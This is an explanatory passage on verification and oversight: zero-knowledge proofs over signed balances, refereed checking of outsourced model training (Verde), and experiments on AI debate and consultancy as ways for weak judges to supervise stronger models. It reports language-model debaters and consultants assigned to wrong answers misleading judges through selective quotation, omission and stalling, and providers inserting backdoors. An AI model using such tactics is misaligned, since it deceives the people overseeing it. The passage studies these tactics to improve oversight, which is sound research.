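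The bank writes the applicant's number, 7,300, as 13 binary digits, commits to each digit and signs the list of commitments. It gives him the list, the signature and the 13 secret exponents. He shows the landlord the list and the signature, and she learns that the bank vouches for some number between 0 and 8,191.

### Proving "at least 5,000"

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and gives her no other information. Canetti and colleagues compare a sealed number with a public one digit by digit. A number is at least 5,000 exactly when, for every 1 in the binary form of 5,000, it has a 1 in the same place or a 1 further left where 5,000 has a 0. Since 5,000 = 4,096 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 8, the applicant has five statements to prove:

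| Place where 5,000 has a 1 | Places where the balance needs at least one 1 | True of 7,300? | True of 4,900? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | Yes | Yes |
| 512 | 2,048, 1,024 or 512 | Yes | Yes |
| 256 | 2,048, 1,024 or 256 | Yes | Yes |
| 128 | 2,048, 1,024 or 128 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 2,048, 1,024, 64, 32, 16 or 8 | Yes | Yes |

A commitment C holds a 1 if the applicant knows an exponent ρ such that C = h^ρ in modular arithmetic. He can prove that he knows ρ without revealing it.

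1. He draws a random number r and sends A = h^r.
2. The landlord sends a random number e.
3. He replies with z = r + eρ.
4. She checks that h^z = A × C^e.

In the small example, let ρ = 4 and r = 6, so C = 12 and A = 16. If she sends 2, he computes 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 and subtracts 11 to get 3, because the powers of 3 repeat after 11 steps. She finds that 3³ and 16 × 12² both leave a remainder of 4.

Anyone who could answer two different values of e for the same A could calculate ρ from the answers. So a cheater who doesn't know ρ can answer at most one value, which he has to guess before he sends A. With 11 possible values he succeeds one time in 11, and with 2¹²⁸ values practically never.

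The landlord learns nothing new from the exchange, because she could have made up an identical-looking record by choosing z and e first and then calculating the A that fits. Liu and Green's definition likewise requires that an efficient program, the simulator, can produce imitation proofs without the secret, and that no feasible test can distinguish these from real ones.

To prove that at least one of several commitments holds a 1, he runs the exchange for all of them at once, and she fixes only the sum of the numbers e. He can choose all but one e in advance and make up those exchanges, but the sum determines the last e, so he has to answer that exchange honestly. She can't tell which exchange that is.

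He can also avoid the back-and-forth by computing each e as a hash of the messages he has sent so far. The whole proof is then a single message, like the evidence in a disclosure game.

### Choosing the event to prove

The applicant could also prove that his balance is between 7,000 and 8,000, or that it is an even number. Canetti and colleagues explain how to extend the method to any computation on sealed data. The prover seals every intermediate bit and proves that each follows from the ones before it. This is similar to how Alice wrote out every gate of the circuit in cross-examination, except that here nobody else can read the values. If t is the signed balance, the applicant can prove any event E that contains t, as long as an efficient algorithm can test whether a number is in E.

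This is complete provability, which economists since Grossman and Milgrom have often assumed to derive unravelling. Here it follows from a signature and an assumption about computing, but it covers only what the bank has signed. If some banks don't issue signatures, their customers have no proof, and Dye's model applies again. The applicant can prove that this account holds less than $8,000, but not that he has no other account.

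A signature can even make Milgrom's "I have reported everything I know" checkable, if the signer keeps the complete record. If a laboratory signs the number of tests it ran along with all their results, a drug company can prove it has left out none of that laboratory's tests, though it could still have used a second laboratory.

The landlord can still draw conclusions from what the applicant chose to prove, even if the proof itself reveals nothing extra. If she sets a minimum of $5,000 for everyone, she learns only that he has at least that much. But if he chooses the $5,000 minimum himself and she knows that he wants to look as rich as possible, she can conclude, like Grossman's apple buyer, that he has exactly $5,000. To correct her, he has to prove his exact balance. He therefore keeps his privacy only if she, or the law, decides in advance what he must prove.

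### Proofs, arguments and the cost of forgery

Complexity theorists reserve the word "proof" for a system that is sound against any cheater, even one with unlimited computing power. An argument is sound only against cheaters with bounded computing power. The applicant is giving an argument, because with unlimited power he could find an exponent that opens a sealed 0 as a 1, or work out the bank's secret key.

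Engineers accept the weaker guarantee because it lets them verify more kinds of computation. Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues (2014) write in *Verifiable computation using multiple provers* that protocols based on interactive proofs are efficient only for a limited class of computations. Protocols based on arguments apply to a much larger class, but they require a great deal of setup work, which users have to spread over many runs.

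Canetti and colleagues compare their guarantee to the one behind the lock icon in a web browser. Their guarantee holds if certain well-studied problems are as hard as mathematicians think and the cheater doesn't have exceedingly high computing power. A cheater could still succeed by a lucky guess, but the probability is tiny. They expect large enough quantum computers, if anyone builds them, to break the scheme with g and h, and they point to replacements that should survive.

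An economist would call such a message costly to forge. An applicant with $4,900 can in principle send a valid "at least 5,000", but he has to pay for the computation. If the flat is worth $2,000 to him, he will forge the proof whenever that costs less than $2,000. Liu and Green put the security of their proofs at 128 bits, meaning the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around ten trillion years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. Because of attacks published since 2016, many cryptographers now rate the type of curve that Liu and Green use closer to 100 bits, or about 40,000 years on the same machine. The landlord can therefore ignore what the flat is worth to the applicant, which she couldn't do if she relied on a fine to deter him.

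However, a forger has to pay for each forged deed, while a thief who steals the bank's secret key can then sign any balance for anyone at no further expense. The landlord also has to consider the cheapest way to cheat, which may be a $500 bribe to a bank clerk rather than ten trillion years of computing. Repeating the exchange makes a lucky guess less likely but won't reveal a stolen key.

### A hidden price that the seller can't change

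Several earlier results depended on one party committing to a rule, such as the buyer's rule of purchasing only with proof. Economists usually assume that a party commits by publishing the rule. But publishing may reveal too much, because a buyer who sees a monopolist's price may be able to work out the monopolist's costs.

A trusted go-between could keep the rule secret. Canetti and colleagues retell the story of Goethe, who wanted to know what his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price.

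With a commitment, Goethe wouldn't have needed the lawyer. The seller sends the buyer a commitment to his price s, and she then states the most she would pay, v. If s is at most v, he opens the commitment and she buys at s. Otherwise, he proves that s is greater than v, using the same method the applicant used for his balance, and she learns nothing else about s.

The seller can also prove that a hidden rule gives buyers no reason to lie. In another of Canetti and colleagues' examples, the seller has two hidden prices, s₁ for a one-half chance of getting the item and s₂ for the remaining one-half chance. A buyer who reports a value of v gets nothing if v/2 is below s₁. If v/2 is at least s₁ but below s₂, she pays s₁ and gets the item with probability one half. If v/2 is at least as high as both prices, she pays both and gets the item for certain.

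Suppose s₁ = 50 and s₂ = 30. A buyer who values the item at 90 gets nothing if she is honest, because half her value, 45, is below 50. If she claims to value it at 100, she gets it for 80 and gains 10. If the prices are swapped, honesty gets her a half chance at the item for a price of 30, which is worth 45 − 30 = 15 to her, while the same lie gains her 10. Honesty is always best exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂, so the seller proves that this holds for his two sealed prices before the buyer speaks.

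Canetti and colleagues prove that, under the computational assumptions above, a designer can commit to any mechanism (a set of rules that turns people's reports into outcomes) and run it without disclosing it. They say that a smartwatch could handle the computation for the simple pricing examples. They also explain that zero-knowledge proofs have been hard to apply elsewhere because a prover needs an exact formal statement to prove, and in many applications nobody is sure what it should be. Economists, however, agree on what it means for a rule to make honesty optimal.

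### Two servers and one disputed step

Proving a long computation takes much more computation than proving something about a bank balance. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a neural network with 125 million parameters, it cites over a minute to prove a single pass through the network and about 15 minutes to prove one training step.

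A client who can hire two servers has an option that takes less computation. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) show how a weak client can give the same job to several servers and be guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one of them is honest. A majority vote would require most of the servers to be honest.

Suppose the job takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps and the two servers return different answers. The state after any step is everything in the computer's memory at that point, which may be too much for the client to read, so the servers send her only hashes of their states. Each hash commits the server to one state, because nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash.

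The client, who acts as referee, uses binary search to find the first step where the servers' reported states differ. Suppose one server cheated at step 700,000 and every state it reports from that step on is wrong.

| Round | Step the referee asks about | The two hashes | Where the dispute lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 524,288 | Agree | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Differ | 524,288 to 786,432 |
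| 3 | 655,360 | Agree | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Differ | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 or 700,000 | | 699,999 to 700,000 |

After 20 rounds, the servers agree on the state after step 699,999 but disagree on the state after step 700,000. The referee reruns that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

A single step usually reads and changes only a few places in memory, so she doesn't need the whole state. The servers can build a Merkle tree by hashing the contents of the memory in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that one place held a certain value, a server sends that value and one hash for each level of the tree, which comes to 30 hashes for a memory with a billion places.

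Alice and Bob's debate about a machine's midpoint also took 20 rounds for a million steps, but the verifier had to read every state Alice named. With hashes, a referee can handle states of any size, but she is protected only against cheaters who can't break the hash function. *Refereed delegation of computation* also gives a one-round protocol that is secure without such an assumption, but it works for a narrower class of computations, roughly those that many processors can finish very quickly in parallel. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype of the halving protocol for Windows programs and reported that it was practical on commercial cloud servers.

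### Refereeing the training of a neural network

Arun and colleagues adapted this method to machine learning. Many companies rent computing power to train their models. A dishonest provider could charge for more training time than it used, or insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers).

In Verde, the referee first finds the training step at which two providers diverge, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. She recalculates only that operation, which Arun and colleagues say takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Each provider sends up to about 100 hashes at a time instead of halving the range, so three rounds are enough to search a million training steps. The providers save their state only at those 100 points during training and rerun the disputed stretch to fill in the rest. This adds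 less than 1.1% to the original work, but a model with 8 billion parameters requires a few terabytes of storage.

The main difficulty is that two honest providers can get different answers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. If we keep three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Different graphics processors add in different orders, so a referee who compared hashes could end up rejecting an honest provider. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order on every machine, and they measured how much extra time it takes:

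| Model and processor | Running the model | Training or fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% |

The client also pays for everything twice, so training the smaller model on two A100s costs about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much as an ordinary run, and on two T4s about 9.5 times. That is still around a thousand times cheaper than a cryptographic proof. But these measurements cover only RepOps, on a single processor and at a numerical precision that takes more memory than the ones many developers now use. Developers train large models on many processors at once, and Arun and colleagues left that case to future work.

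Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), citing Verde, say in *Refereed Learning* that a protocol of this kind is already in commercial use, with competing providers who have a financial reason to be truthful. Verde's guarantee requires at least one honest provider. If both providers return the same wrong model, the referee has no dispute to settle, so Arun and colleagues recommend choosing providers who are unlikely to collude or share a data centre.

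### What the signature can't cover

Suppose a bank clerk types 7,300 when the customer has 3,700. The bank signs the wrong figure, and the customer's proof of "at least 5,000" passes every check. The argument is sound, because the sealed number is at least 5,000. In the notation for evidence, the message proves that the sender is someone for whom the bank signed a number of at least 5,000, including people who benefited from an error or a bribe.

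The landlord therefore needs to know how often the bank is wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have enough money, and the bank wrongly records that two of the other 200 do. If everyone who can give a proof does so, she sees 802 proofs, and two of them (about 0.25%) are misleading. She can't reduce this share with better cryptography.

Liu and Green face the same limit in applying their system to rental deposits. A tenant and a landlord can prove that they divided the deposit as their contract requires while keeping the contract secret. But an outside evaluator first has to supply the facts, such as whether the tenant damaged the flat, and the proof covers only the calculation that follows. A UN handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) also treats establishing the facts and proving the calculation as separate problems, and it leaves out methods for establishing where data came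 from and whether they are intact.

A referee can go beyond the record if she can observe the world herself, even once. In *Refereed Learning*, a researcher has to choose between two AI models that predict how proteins interact, and she can learn the truth about a protein only through an expensive experiment. She picks a random sample of proteins and asks two provers for the models' predictions and the experimental results. If the provers disagree, she checks one disputed value herself, by experiment if necessary, and then relies on the prover who reported it correctly. This works if at least one prover is honest and has done the experiments.

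She must be able to choose which experiment to run. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that if she sees true results only for proteins drawn at random, she needs at least 1/η results to be sure of picking a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's. For a margin of 0.1%, she needs at least 1,000 experiments, even with the provers' help.

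## AI debates in which the arguments are pixels or single facts

In the first experiment on AI debate, Irving and colleagues gave the judge pixels from an image, which nobody could fake. They wanted to know whether a weak judge can supervise stronger systems, but in 2018 most AI systems were still weaker than people. So they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning.

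### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with bright strokes on a black background. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues first trained to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels picked at random. It got 59.4% right with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then stopped training it and ran the debates.

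1. Both debaters see the whole image, and the judge sees none of it.
2. One debater names the true digit and the other names a false one.
3. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has six (or four).
4. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

Debaters could not show false pixels, because the rules let them choose only which real pixel to show. They were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could run the judge to check what it would output. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits, and the honest debater got credit only if none of them won.

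| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if the liar names no digit in advance | Honest wins if the liar names a digit in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so it can switch from one wrong digit to another as the debaters reveal pixels. It can't do this if it has to name a digit first. The last two columns give win rates for a debater who had to argue for the truth, so they don't measure how often two debaters would argue for the truth if they were free to choose.

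### Why this is a disclosure game

Irving and colleagues' theorem about PSPACE covers a judge who has the question in front of her but can't work out the answer. The judge in the pixel game instead lacks facts about the image. In economic terms, the image is the debaters' type, and each pixel is a message they can send only if the image has that brightness in that place. The experiment is therefore a disclosure game with two senders who hold the same hard evidence. OpenAI, where Irving and colleagues worked, described each pixel as a stand-in for a point in a spoken discussion. Unlike a spoken point, though, a pixel in this game can't be false.

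The evidence is also one-sided, as in the piano example, because a debater can show where there is ink but not where there is none. The judge's mistakes reflect this, since the liar did best by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. As Irving and colleagues point out, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel, which has no ink, where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow this.

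The judge had trained on random pixels, so it treated the debaters' pixels as random too. The receiver in an economist's disclosure game would consider why a debater picked them. A later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, reports experiments on how much this difference matters. The judge sees four of an image's 36 patches. Either two debaters choose the patches, or a single adviser names an answer and chooses all four.

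When the judge had trained only on random patches, the adviser's accuracy fell as it optimised harder, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly steady, and at full strength it beat the adviser by 4.8 to 22.9 points. Averaging the judge's verdict over all 58,905 possible sets of four patches, with no one selecting among them, came within 2.9 points of debate's best accuracy.

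The experimenters then trained judges on the patches that debaters and advisers actually choose. On MNIST, a judge that also saw the claimed digits was right 94.4% of the time with one adviser and at most 94.1% with two debaters. Debate didn't do meaningfully better on the other images they tried either. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' finding that a buyer who reasons well may not need competition. The result may not generalize far beyond images, since even random patches of a picture are informative. The post notes that random lines from a book, by contrast, would rarely answer a question about it.

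### Feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game. In its model, a world is a list of features w₁, w₂, and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of these features. That value also lies between 0 and 1, and for a yes-or-no question it is either 1 or 0.

Both debaters see every feature. They name their answers, a₁ and a₂, and then take turns making N claims each, all of the form "feature i has value x". The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each world is, updates them on the claims and ends with an estimate f̂. Debater 1 scores

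u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and debater 2 scores the negative of this. Each therefore wants the judge to end up close to his own answer and far from his opponent's. The judge can also test one feature per debate.

A claim such as "feature 7 has value 1" is cheap talk unless the judge can test it. Kovařík and Carey assume that every such claim is true. They reason that lying is a bad move if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it.

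### How one test makes every claim credible

Letting either debater object to a claim turns cheap talk into hard evidence. After an objection, the judge tests the feature in question, the debate ends, and whoever was wrong about that feature loses.

1. Alice considers saying that feature 7 is 1 when it is 0.
2. Bob sees feature 7 and knows he will win if he objects, so he would object.
3. Alice expects this and doesn't tell the lie.
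4. Bob leaves her true claims alone, because he would lose by objecting to them.
5. The judge can therefore believe any claim that nobody contests, and she never has to use her test.

Alice can still make false claims, but she would lose by doing so. The messages she will send in world w are therefore the claims "feature i has value wᵢ". These form an evidence structure M(w) of the kind that economists take as given, but here it follows from a single test and an opponent. With a random check, deterring one lie among many claims would require an enormous penalty. Bob makes exposure certain, so even a small loss is enough to deter Alice from lying.

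Irving and colleagues used the same reasoning in a game for human players, who argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel to prove it. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green above or below the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until he makes a claim that one pixel can disprove. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but left formal trials for later.

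The argument needs four things:

- an opponent who knows the true value and wants to expose the lie
- a test that returns the true value
- a penalty that outweighs what the liar stands to gain
- a lie that the judge can expose by testing one claim

Kovařík and Carey mention that debaters may have imperfect information, for instance about which restaurant a person would enjoy. Suppose that feature 7 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, that Bob sees it only 60% of the time, and that he objects only when he knows Alice is wrong. Alice gains 1 if a lie stands and loses 0.5 if he exposes it. A lie is then worth

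0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1

so she says "1" whatever the truth is. Of the claims that Bob lets stand, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%, are true. The judge can't tell whether he agreed or didn't know, which is the buyer's problem in Dye's model. If Bob never sees the feature, Alice's claim is cheap talk again. He also needs a chance to object after her last claim, or she will save her lie for the end.

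An unreliable test also causes trouble for honest debaters. If it gives the wrong value 10% of the time, a debater who is about to lose has a reason to object to a true claim, since he would otherwise lose and objecting gives him a one in ten chance of winning. If the test has a lasting fault, such as a judge who always misreads faint pixels, debaters can safely claim whatever the test would confirm.

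The penalty is hard to arrange because scores in feature debate can't fall below −1. Suppose Alice has answered 0, Bob has answered 1, and the judge is about to conclude correctly that the answer is 1. Alice is already heading for −1, so she loses nothing by trying a lie that Bob might miss. The prospect of losing has to deter her earlier, when she chooses her answer.

For the fourth condition, suppose Alice says that most of 99 features are 1, when only 49 are. Bob can show that one feature is 0, but this doesn't contradict her. If she has to list 50 features that are 1, at least one entry is false, and Bob can point to it. The judge can't refute a false general claim with one test until someone has broken it into claims about single features.

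### True facts and a wrong verdict

Even if all four conditions hold, Alice and Bob can choose which true facts to reveal. Kovařík and Carey show that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail.

The smallest example has one round and two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer is their exclusive-or (xor), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the bits are 1 and 0, so the correct answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers ½.

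Alice reveals that the first bit is 1, which doesn't help the judge because the xor still depends on the second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Bob could settle the question by revealing the second bit, but he would lose, so he reveals an irrelevant third feature instead. The judge stays at ½, so Bob scores 0.5 and Alice scores −0.5, even though her answer is correct. The result is the same if Bob goes first. If Bob had answered 0, he would also have withheld the second bit, and they would have tied. Both debaters therefore do best to answer ½, which is wrong by ½ whatever the bits are.

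The debaters in this debate could not say anything false. But unfakeable claims alone don't guarantee a true verdict, because the verdict also depends on which facts the debaters leave out and how the judge interprets those omissions.

The error can be larger. Suppose the question is whether two features both have their highest value, and each has 100 equally likely values. If they do, Alice can prove it for one feature while Bob stalls, and the judge ends up giving the true answer a 1% chance. Kovařík and Carey let the features vary continuously, and the judge's final estimate is then 0 when the truth is 1.

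A debater can also stall with relevant facts. Suppose a used car is sound, and Bob truthfully reveals that a warning light came on last week. Alice can explain that the sensor was faulty, but this takes a turn. If she needs three facts to explain each warning light, she uses three turns for every one of Bob's. In Kovařík and Carey's version, the problem and its explanation are equally unlikely beforehand, so the judge has no reason to expect either until a debater brings it up.

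On some questions, the judge's belief swings back and forth. Suppose the answer is the xor of five features (1 if an odd number of them are 1), each feature is 1 with probability 1%, and all five happen to be 1. As the debaters reveal them one at a time, the judge's probability for the right answer goes from 5% to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. Such a world is rare if the judge's beliefs are correct, but it could be typical if they are badly biased. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes their scores a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

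Feature debate does better when each fact is independent evidence. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and each debater plays his strongest facts. Short debates can still mislead the judge. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has five facts that each double the odds in her favour, and Bob has one that divides them by eight. All the evidence together favours Alice by 4 to 1, but after one round the odds are 4 to 1 against her, and they become even only after three. Since no later fact is stronger than the ones already played, the judge can work out how far the remaining facts could shift the odds.

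### A judge who notices stalling

Kovařík and Carey's judge naively ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyer could solve the two-bit problem. Suppose the debaters may answer only 0 or 1, and Alice answers 1 while Bob answers 0. Alice reveals that the first bit is 1, and Bob stalls. If the second bit were also 1, Bob could have won by revealing it, so it must be 0 and Alice is right.

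The judge can turn this into a rule that whoever stalls first loses. If the first speaker is lying, he can stall and lose at once, or reveal one bit and let his opponent reveal the other. If the second speaker is lying, he can only stall or prove himself wrong. The rule therefore gives the right answer for every pair of bits, whoever starts. But the judge has to know that both debaters can see both bits. If Bob can't see the second bit, the judge learns nothing about it when he stalls.

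### Claims about many features at once

Kovařík and Carey thought that debaters should also be able to make high-level claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", and have to stand by them. They show how much this can help with an example in which the question is the xor of 2²⁰ features. In feature debate, one debater would need about a million turns to reveal them all.

Now suppose Alice writes out a running answer: the xor of the first feature, of the first two, of the first three, and so on. If her final answer is wrong, Bob points to the first wrong entry, as in the cross-examination of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The judge compares that entry with the one before it and tests the feature that separates them. She still tests only one feature, as in feature debate, but Alice has now committed to a million connected claims.

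Bob still has to know which entry is wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, recount how Barnes (2020) identified the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater with limited computing power can easily construct a false argument that an equally capable opponent can't easily refute. A protocol called doubly-efficient debate first solved this for a limited class of problems. Prover-estimator debate (2025) extended the solution to problems that debaters can break into parts without making the answer too sensitive to small errors, but it guaranteed honest answers only on average over many questions.

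Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same problems and gives a guarantee for each question. Bob can either dispute one of Alice's claims or object that her argument depends too heavily on single claims. For example, Alice might argue that most of 99 published papers support some assumption.

- If she lists 66 supporting papers but there is no majority, at most 49 really support it. At least 17 entries are false, so Bob hits one about 26% of the time by picking at random.
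- If she lists exactly 50, a single false entry may be enough to create the majority, and a random pick finds it only 2% of the time. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

A disputed claim may rest on further claims. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at each level, then after three levels he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge directly. The debaters therefore have to repeat the debate many times, though this is still far less work than checking all 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as an oracle and uses no information about how people arrive at their answers.

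The rule against sensitive arguments can also make Alice lose when she is right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her list is correct, but Bob can still object to it, so she has to find a less sensitive argument. This problem is extreme for xor, because changing any one feature changes the answer. Bob can win with one test if he knows where Alice's running answer goes wrong, but if she makes a single mistake and carries it forward consistently, and he has to guess where it is, he will find the faulty step about one time in a million.

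## Language-model debates with verified quotations

In the pixel game, debaters chose which parts of an image to show but couldn't alter them. Researchers have since run debates about written stories on the same principle. Two debaters who have read a story argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hasn't read it. They can write whatever they like, but software checks their quotations against the story and marks those that match word for word as verified.

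*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates with verified quotations, using people as judges and both people and GPT-4 as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only language models as debaters, and both people and language models as judges. Both papers used hard reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories, taken from a collection called QuALITY, because few judges could answer them from general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

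### What a verified quotation proves

Michael and colleagues let each debater write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. Treat the text of the story as the debater's type t, and suppose for simplicity that she quotes one passage per turn. Her hard evidence is then

M(t) = {q : q is a passage of t with at most 250 characters}

A verified quotation q proves only that the text contains q. A debater's claims about what the words mean, what comes before and after them, and whether another page contradicts them are still cheap talk.

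One of the stories, "The Cool War", follows a Russian spy named Pashkov. The question is why he sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Two passages matter most:

- q₁: Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."
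- q₂: Pashkov leaves "the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans" in a stolen car.

Write s for the story as published, and s′ for an imaginary version in which Pashkov really is arming the Cubans against the Americans and never plants the invoice. Then

q₁ ∈ M(s) and q₁ ∈ M(s′), but q₂ ∈ M(s) and q₂ ∉ M(s′)

So q₁ is genuine but doesn't distinguish between the two versions, while q₂ rules out s′. A judge who sees only q₁ will probably lean towards the wrong answer, because the words sound like a motive. In one debate on this question, two GPT-4 debaters quoted q₁ to support opposite answers.

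A debater can also change how a sentence reads by quoting half of it. In another story, "Muck Man", doctors adapt people's bodies to life on other planets, and the debate is about the main benefit of doing so. An expert arguing for the wrong answer, superhuman powers, quoted a doctor's promise to have the patient "jumping like a grasshopper despite the double gravity", but left out the start of the sentence, where the doctor offers to make the patient think that mud feels better than fur. The judge learned this only because she kept asking for the missing words. By asking questions, she also learned of a law that let convicts earn their freedom early by working on these planets, which supports the correct answer, efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

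Quotations are one-sided evidence. A debater can prove that a story contains certain words by quoting them, but to prove that it doesn't, she would have to quote the whole text. At 250 characters a turn, that would take 111 turns for a story of average length (27,700 characters). If she falsely claims that some words never appear, though, an opponent can refute her with one quotation.

### One adviser with something to hide

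Both teams measured what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers and the judge asks questions. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of the common practice of training a language model to get high ratings from people for its answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true.

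"The Cool War" shows how omitted evidence can leave a judge favoring the wrong answer. A human consultant who had to defend the wrong answer quoted q₁ repeatedly. The suspicious judge asked what someone on the other side would quote. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with a cache of arms, but not that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't mention the invoice. She ended with 60% on the wrong answer. When two people debated the same question, the debater for the correct answer quoted q₂, and the judge in that debate ended with 99% on the correct answer.

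Participants discussed tactics in feedback sessions. A dishonest consultant could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, and no opponent was present to produce any. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Still, in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

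### How much an opponent helps

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, and collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. A judge ended each session when she chose and gave a probability for each answer. Her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who said 50–50 at once would score −1.

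Khan and colleagues used three rounds and limited each transcript to 900 words. For the main comparison, their debaters and consultants wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. In the final phase, 21 people screened from a group of 30 made 953 judgements.

| Experts | Judge | Accuracy with a consultant | Accuracy with a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
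| People (2023) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language model | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues ran the 2023 sessions, and Khan and colleagues ran the 2024 ones. Without an expert, people in Khan and colleagues' study got 60% right and the language model got 48%, so the model wasn't answering from memory of the stories.

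Debate had no advantage with GPT-4 as the expert in 2023. Michael and colleagues put this down partly to poor debating. GPT-4 debaters gave less than half as much new quotation per round as human debaters, and often repeated quotations they had already used. GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. It therefore misled judges in 13% of the cases where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants.

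According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a third study, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), also found that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Michael and colleagues report that earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns on QuALITY questions. In those experiments, however, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and debaters had little chance to answer each other.

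The size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant defends the wrong answer. Assuming that exactly half of the human consultants did so, judges were right about 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy if consultants defended the right answer 86% of the time. The percentage needed is probably lower, because judges who knew that consultants were usually right would trust them more.

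Over a whole session, human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story and human consultants 5.8%, so debate didn't do better by showing judges more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, so the debater doesn't have to prove everything. Feature debate relies on the same mechanism but has stricter rules. Judges in these human debates had no instruction to punish lies automatically, though they usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

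The scores look worse than the accuracy figures. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges with a consultant would have scored higher by answering 50–50 at the start. The penalty for extra rounds caused part of the loss, since consultancies averaged four rounds and debates 2.7.

### Switching the quotations off

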